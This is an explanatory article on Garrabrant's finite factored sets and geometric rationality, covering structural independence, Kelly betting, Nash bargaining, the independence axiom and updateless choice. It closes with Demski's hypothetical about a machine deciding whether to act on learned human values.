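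### Structural independence

*Factored space models* restates the theory in more standard statistical language, using a formulation by Matthias Mayer. Mayer starts with the factors, which are independent sources of randomness, and takes all combinations of their values as the set of possible outcomes. Variables are functions of the outcome rather than partitions. Orthogonality becomes structural independence, meaning that two variables depend on separate sources of randomness. The fundamental theorem still holds, with a more elegant proof, also by Mayer.

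Garrabrant and colleagues compare structural independence with d-separation, the rule for finding conditional independences in a causal graph by tracing the paths between nodes. For example, a thermometer might show the temperature of a gas plus some random error, where the temperature is a function of the particles' energies. Once we know the temperature, learning the energies doesn't help us predict the reading. The energies determine the temperature, so if we know them, the reading gives us no further information about the temperature. But the reading does depend on the energies and temperature together.

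No causal graph can represent all three facts. If the reading is d-separated from the energies given the temperature, and from the temperature given the energies, then it is also d-separated from both together. Structural independence does not follow this rule, so it can represent the gas correctly.

Structural independence differs from ordinary independence, which means that one variable gives no information about another. Two variables are structurally independent when they share no source of randomness. For example, when a message is encrypted by XORing it with a random key of fair bits, the message is independent of the key and of the encrypted text in the ordinary sense, though the two together reveal it. But the message and the encrypted text are structurally dependent, because the encrypted text is computed from the message.

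The paper also shows how to turn any causal graph into a factored space, by giving each node a separate factor for every combination of its parents' values. For a chain of three binary variables, R → S → T, this means one factor for R, two for S and two for T. The space has 32 elements but only eight observable outcomes. For the original nodes, structural independence then agrees exactly with d-separation, and "strictly before" agrees with being an ancestor in the graph. Factored spaces can also capture independences that no graph can, but they can be much larger than graphs, since a node with ten binary parents needs 1,024 factors.

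### Beyond finite sets

Garrabrant's proofs apply only to finite sets. He conjectured that the fundamental theorem also holds for infinite sets with finitely many factors, but expected it to fail with infinitely many. His example amounts to an infinite string of independent bits. Let X be whether every bit is 0, and Y whether every bit is 1. Each depends on all the bits, so they should not be orthogonal. But a distribution that factors cannot give both the all-0 string and the all-1 string positive probability, so X and Y are independent in every such distribution.

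*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025), which began as a master's thesis at the University of Bonn, extends the theorem to any number of factors, including continuous ones. Mayer fixes a reference distribution and considers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference. The history can also vary from outcome to outcome, because a continuous variable usually takes any particular value with probability zero, so it is impossible to condition on each value separately. The theorem then holds as long as "share no factor" means "share no factor, except with probability zero".

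This version avoids Garrabrant's counterexample because the reference distribution must give probability zero to at least one of the two strings, and a question whose answer is almost certain has an empty history. The drawback is that structural independence now also depends on which events have probability zero under the reference distribution, not only on how the variables depend on the factors. Mayer suggests removing the reference distribution as possible future work.

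Mayer also uses the theory to find a causal direction in a toy example and expects further work to lead to better statistical methods for causal discovery.

### Observation and counterfactuals

Garrabrant was more interested in using factored sets to model agents than in inferring factored sets from data. A model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that does not record which factor is the agent. Cartesian frames assume that agent and environment can vary independently. In a factored set, this assumption becomes the claim that they are orthogonal.

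The 2021 paper gives a new definition of observation. An agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, given that the event does not happen, its choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event has happened.

Two well-known puzzles in decision theory fail this test. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor fills a see-through box according to how it expects the agent to choose. The agent does not observe the contents in Garrabrant's sense, because they depend on its choice. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money on tails. On heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails does not observe the coin in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice still affects what it gets on heads.

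Factored sets also let us define counterfactuals by changing the values of some factors and leaving the rest alone. This works well for the factors but not for every variable. In the two-bit example, changing Y means changing either X or Z, and nothing determines which. Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others do not.

An agent facing the five-and-ten problem would still need to find a suitable factored set before using these definitions. The two-bit example shows how to infer part of one from data, but the general problem is much harder. Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide if one variable must come before another, because there are infinitely many possible models to check.

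## Geometric rationality

The parts of an embedded agent may want different things, so a theory of such agents needs to explain how the parts should share control. In *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight LessWrong posts, Garrabrant (2022) proposed multiplying in many places where standard decision theory adds. He had held the posts back, hoping to give them a firmer theoretical basis, but published them in November and December 2022 because readers wanted guidance after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Their connected arguments are much less finished than the theory of finite factored sets.

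### Multiplying instead of adding

The ordinary expectation of a quantity X multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G[X] = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · … = exp(E[log X])

If X is equally likely to be $1 or $100, its ordinary expectation is $50.50 and its geometric expectation, G[X], is $10. X can't be negative, and G[X] is zero if X has any chance of being zero. Maximizing G[X] is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of X, which is how most textbooks put it. Garrabrant prefers G[X] because it is still in dollars, while log dollars have no clear meaning.

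Much of the sequence relies on one mathematical fact. Suppose several parties have weights p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and someone divides a resource among them in shares q₁, q₂, … also adding up to 1. The weighted average p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … is largest when the party with the most weight gets everything, whereas the weighted product q₁^p₁ · q₂^p₂ · … is largest when each party's share equals its weight. Garrabrant thinks of the second division as proportional representation.

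### Kelly betting

Kelly betting means staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, staking a fraction f of wealth multiplies it by 1 + f with probability 0.6 and by 1 − f with probability 0.4. The geometric expectation of this multiplier is (1 + f)^0.6 · (1 − f)^0.4, which is highest at f = 0.2. In the table, typical growth is the rate per bet over a long series.

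| Stake | Average growth per bet | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | −100% |

A bettor who stakes 20% of their wealth on each of 100 bets, and wins the expected 60, ends with about 7.5 times their starting wealth. A bettor who stakes everything each time ends with nothing unless all 100 bets win, which has a probability below 1 in 10²². The average outcome is still about 83 million times the starting wealth, all of it from that one case.

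The 20% also follows from proportional representation. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explainer from December 2025, starts with $100 and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. It allots $60 to a bet on heads and $40 to a bet on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a $20 bet on heads. On Garrabrant's reading, someone who stakes the full $100 on heads is also betting the $40 that belongs to the tails hypothesis.

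*Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* applies the same arithmetic to a bet that the economist Tyler Cowen described to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Cowen asked whether he would accept a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said yes, since the average is 1.02 Earths, but the geometric expectation is zero.

### Thompson sampling

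Thompson sampling is a rule for acting while still learning, in which an agent takes each option with the probability that it is the best one. This is another example of proportional representation, because each hypothesis determines the action with a chance equal to its probability.

The advantage is that the agent keeps exploring. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant imagines an agent that wrongly suspects an action will get it eaten by wolves. If it always maximizes expected reward, it may never take the action and never learn that there are no wolves. Random exploration that becomes rarer over time doesn't reliably fix this. If the agent explores with probability 1/t on day t, it may never test the hypothesis that the wolves come only on days that are powers of two. In Garrabrant's toy model, a Thompson sampler's chance of choosing the right action tends to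 1 if it initially gave the truth some probability.

The guarantee is about what happens eventually. An agent that gives the action a 10% chance of being best will take it 10% of the time, even when the wolves are real.

### Nash bargaining

Nash bargaining picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, where a gain is utility above what that party would get without an agreement. Suppose two people can split $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first gets one unit of utility per dollar and the second gets three. Maximizing total utility gives the second person everything. Maximizing the utility of whoever is worse off gives the first person $75 and the second $25, or 75 units of utility each. If the first person gets x dollars, the product of their gains is x · 3(100 − x), which is largest when each gets $50. The factor of 3 doesn't change the split that maximizes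 the product.

Ignoring that factor is useful because utility has no natural scale. Multiplying someone's utility function by 3 doesn't change their preferences, so there is no obvious way to compare one person's units with another's.

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) uses this to reconcile two moral views. In both, people choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they will be. The utilitarian maximizes the average expected utility, and the egalitarian maximizes the lowest. Garrabrant shows that if lotteries are allowed and everyone can have positive utility at once, everyone's utility can be scaled so that the Nash outcome is best by both standards. In the example, dividing the first person's utility by 50 and the second's by 150 gives each of them 1 at the equal split. The total is then 2 for every split, so none has a higher average, and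 any other split leaves someone below 1.

The general proof starts from the Nash outcome, which has the highest geometric mean, and rescales utilities so that everyone has utility 1 there. Near that point, the average utility and the average logarithm change at the same rate. If another outcome had a higher average utility, mixing in a small chance of it would also raise the average logarithm, so the Nash outcome would not have had the highest geometric mean. Under this rescaling, the Nash outcome therefore has the highest average utility. It is also best for the worst-off, because any outcome that gave everyone more than 1 would have a higher average.

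Nash bargaining uses both arithmetic and geometric expectation. It takes an ordinary average of each person's utility over possible outcomes, then multiplies the results across people. Garrabrant calls the line between the two the arithmetic mean/geometric mean boundary. Inside it, parts may "exploit" each other for the sake of the total. He gives no general rule for where to draw it, and thinks the answer depends on context for one's own subagents, family, country and species.

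### The conflict with the independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing the ordinary expectation of a utility function. One of the axioms, independence, requires that a person's ranking of two options A and B not change when the same chance of a third option C is mixed into both.

Kelly betting on its own is compatible with this, since log wealth can serve as the utility function, but bargaining over lotteries is not. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of (1, 0) and option B gives them (0, 1). Each option has a geometric mean of 0. A fair coin flip between them gives expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), with a geometric mean of 0.5. But A and B are equally good, so by independence a mixture of A and B must be as good as a mixture of B with itself, which is just B. Taking logarithms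 would not turn such a group into an ordinary expected utility maximizer, because the logarithm applies to each person's expected utility rather than to the utility of each outcome. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests that it would.

Garrabrant's argument for giving up the axiom is about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who decide together where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would love. These utilities fit the story:

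| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California is not an option, they choose Boston, since 2 × 4 = 8 is more than 3 × 1 = 3. If California is possible, they compare two plans. "California if possible, otherwise Boston" gives Alice 2 and Bob 8.8 in expectation, for a product of 17.6. "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" gives them 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of about 18. The chance of California has reversed their ranking of the other two cities. Garrabrant thinks they are being fair rather than irrational, because Bob does so well in expectation that Alice should get her way if the offer falls through.

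A defender of the axiom can describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "Atlanta after Bob had a good chance at California" is a different outcome from "Atlanta". One utility function can then represent the couple's preferences. But if an outcome can include the history of every lottery, the axiom rules out almost nothing.

A theorem from the 1950s by the economist John Harsanyi is a more serious challenge. It shows that a group that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and respects unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. One can read this as showing either that fair-minded groups are irrational or that the axioms are wrong for groups. A group that maximizes a weighted sum never strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its outcomes, yet two people with equal claims to a single hat would normally want to flip a coin for it. That seems a good reason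 to doubt the axioms for groups. Garrabrant wants to extend the argument to individuals, but it is weaker there unless a person's conflicting desires have claims to fairness as people do.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson is the best-known critic of Kelly betting. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he rejected the idea that maximizing the geometric mean at each step must come close to maximizing expected utility if the sequence is long enough. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), he granted that a log maximizer will almost surely end up richer than someone with other tastes for risk. But ending up richer with high probability is a different goal from satisfying those tastes. On the 60% bet, a cautious bettor whose utility is −1/wealth should stake about 10%, however many bets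 are left, while one who values every dollar equally should stake everything.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, points to advantages of the Kelly strategy, such as maximizing median wealth and reaching large goals fastest, but admits that it can call for extremely large short-term bets. These are good reasons for anyone who wants those things, but Samuelson's point was that not everyone does. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* also argues that the long run can be very long for risky investments. With the 60% bet, someone staking 20% needs roughly 1,000 rounds to be 95% likely to be ahead of someone staking 10%.

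Garrabrant's main argument avoids this dispute because it rests on fairness between hypotheses rather than on who ends up richest. But hypotheses are not people, and a false one is not harmed when its share of the money goes elsewhere. A bettor who wants only the highest average has no evident reason to be fair to them. Garrabrant also suggests, in *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, that natural selection may have favoured geometric instincts because Kelly bettors tend to end up with all the money. He calls this second argument "far from sound", and at most it would explain the instincts, not justify them.

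### Where zero lies

Rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest product, but moving their zero point can. Utility, unlike dollars, has no natural zero. Adding 10 to each of Bob's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged, but Atlanta (3 × 11 = 33) then beats Boston (2 × 14 = 28) even without California.

Nash sets each party's zero at its fallback, the outcome it would get without a deal. With two parties, the fallback is often clear, although either might make threats to worsen the other's. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that a party's fallback depends on which of the others would still cooperate when there are three or more parties. If two societies each bargain internally and then with each other, subtracting each society's fallback can also make the result differ from what all their members would have agreed in a single negotiation. This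 counts against the hope that the same rule could work at every scale, from parts of a mind to nations.

*Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* raises further problems with zero. If every action carries a tiny risk of a zero-utility outcome, all actions score zero. Or suppose the last 1,000 people alive can choose between a 51% chance that all survive and a guarantee that a random 500 do. The geometric expectation of lives saved favours the guarantee, though it lowers each person's chance of survival from 51% to 50%. Both problems come from multiplying across outcomes. Garrabrant's bargaining rule avoids them because it averages across outcomes first and multiplies only across people. A tiny risk of zero then lowers a person's expected utility only slightly, and the 1,000 people get the gamble they would vote for.

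### Keeping to the plan

Garrabrant argues that the couple would refuse to switch from Atlanta to Boston even after Bob's job offer falls through. They are updateless, meaning that they follow the plan they would have chosen before learning the news, and that plan took into account how Bob would benefit in the worlds where the offer came. If they instead paid a little to switch, they would be paying to undo their own plan, which is the kind of exploitable inconsistency that the axioms are supposed to prevent.

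*Respecting your Local Preferences* gives an example of how reopening the bargain can leave both sides worse off. A person could be in any of five worlds and divides their time in each between playing video games and trying to save the world. Effort is twice as effective in world 2 as in world 1, three times as effective in world 3, and so on. The part of the person that wants to save the world has two thirds of the bargaining power. If the parts bargain after learning which world they are in, the person always spends two thirds of the time trying to save it. If they bargain beforehand, the best plan is to work full-time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and play full-time in worlds 1 and 2. Across the five worlds, the advance plan yields 12 units of effective effort instead of 10, and 2 worlds' worth of gaming instead of 1⅔.

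So the agent can stay consistent only by letting lost possibilities govern its choices. Two couples with identical tastes and options might move to different cities because one couple once had a chance to move to California. Garrabrant would extend this to bargains that a couple never discussed but would have made, and it is unclear how far back they should look. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which updateless agents keep their properties over time, but the agents it considers maximize expected utility.

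### A bargain between hypotheses about values

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) combines Nash bargaining with updateless decision theory (UDT) to fix a different problem. Suppose a superintelligent machine will soon learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies, and the two are equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that the correct value applies equally to what the machine would have done in the other case. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, against 95 for making whichever thing humans turn out to value. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

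Demski's proposal treats the two hypotheses as bargaining parties. The fallback is what an ordinary agent that learns from evidence would do, and the machine may depart from it only in ways that leave neither hypothesis worse off. In this case, no departure helps both, so the machine makes what humans value. Demski describes the link to Garrabrant's work as weak because the chosen policy still maximizes expected utility, only with fairer starting probabilities than the ones the machine actually holds. The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other and the product of gains can never exceed zero.

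One reader objected that if both hypotheses care equally about all worlds, rainbows are the better choice because they are cheaper. Demski agreed that this is true if the even odds describe what people actually want. But if people have definite values that they cannot yet state, always making rainbows risks a catastrophe that the bargain would avoid.
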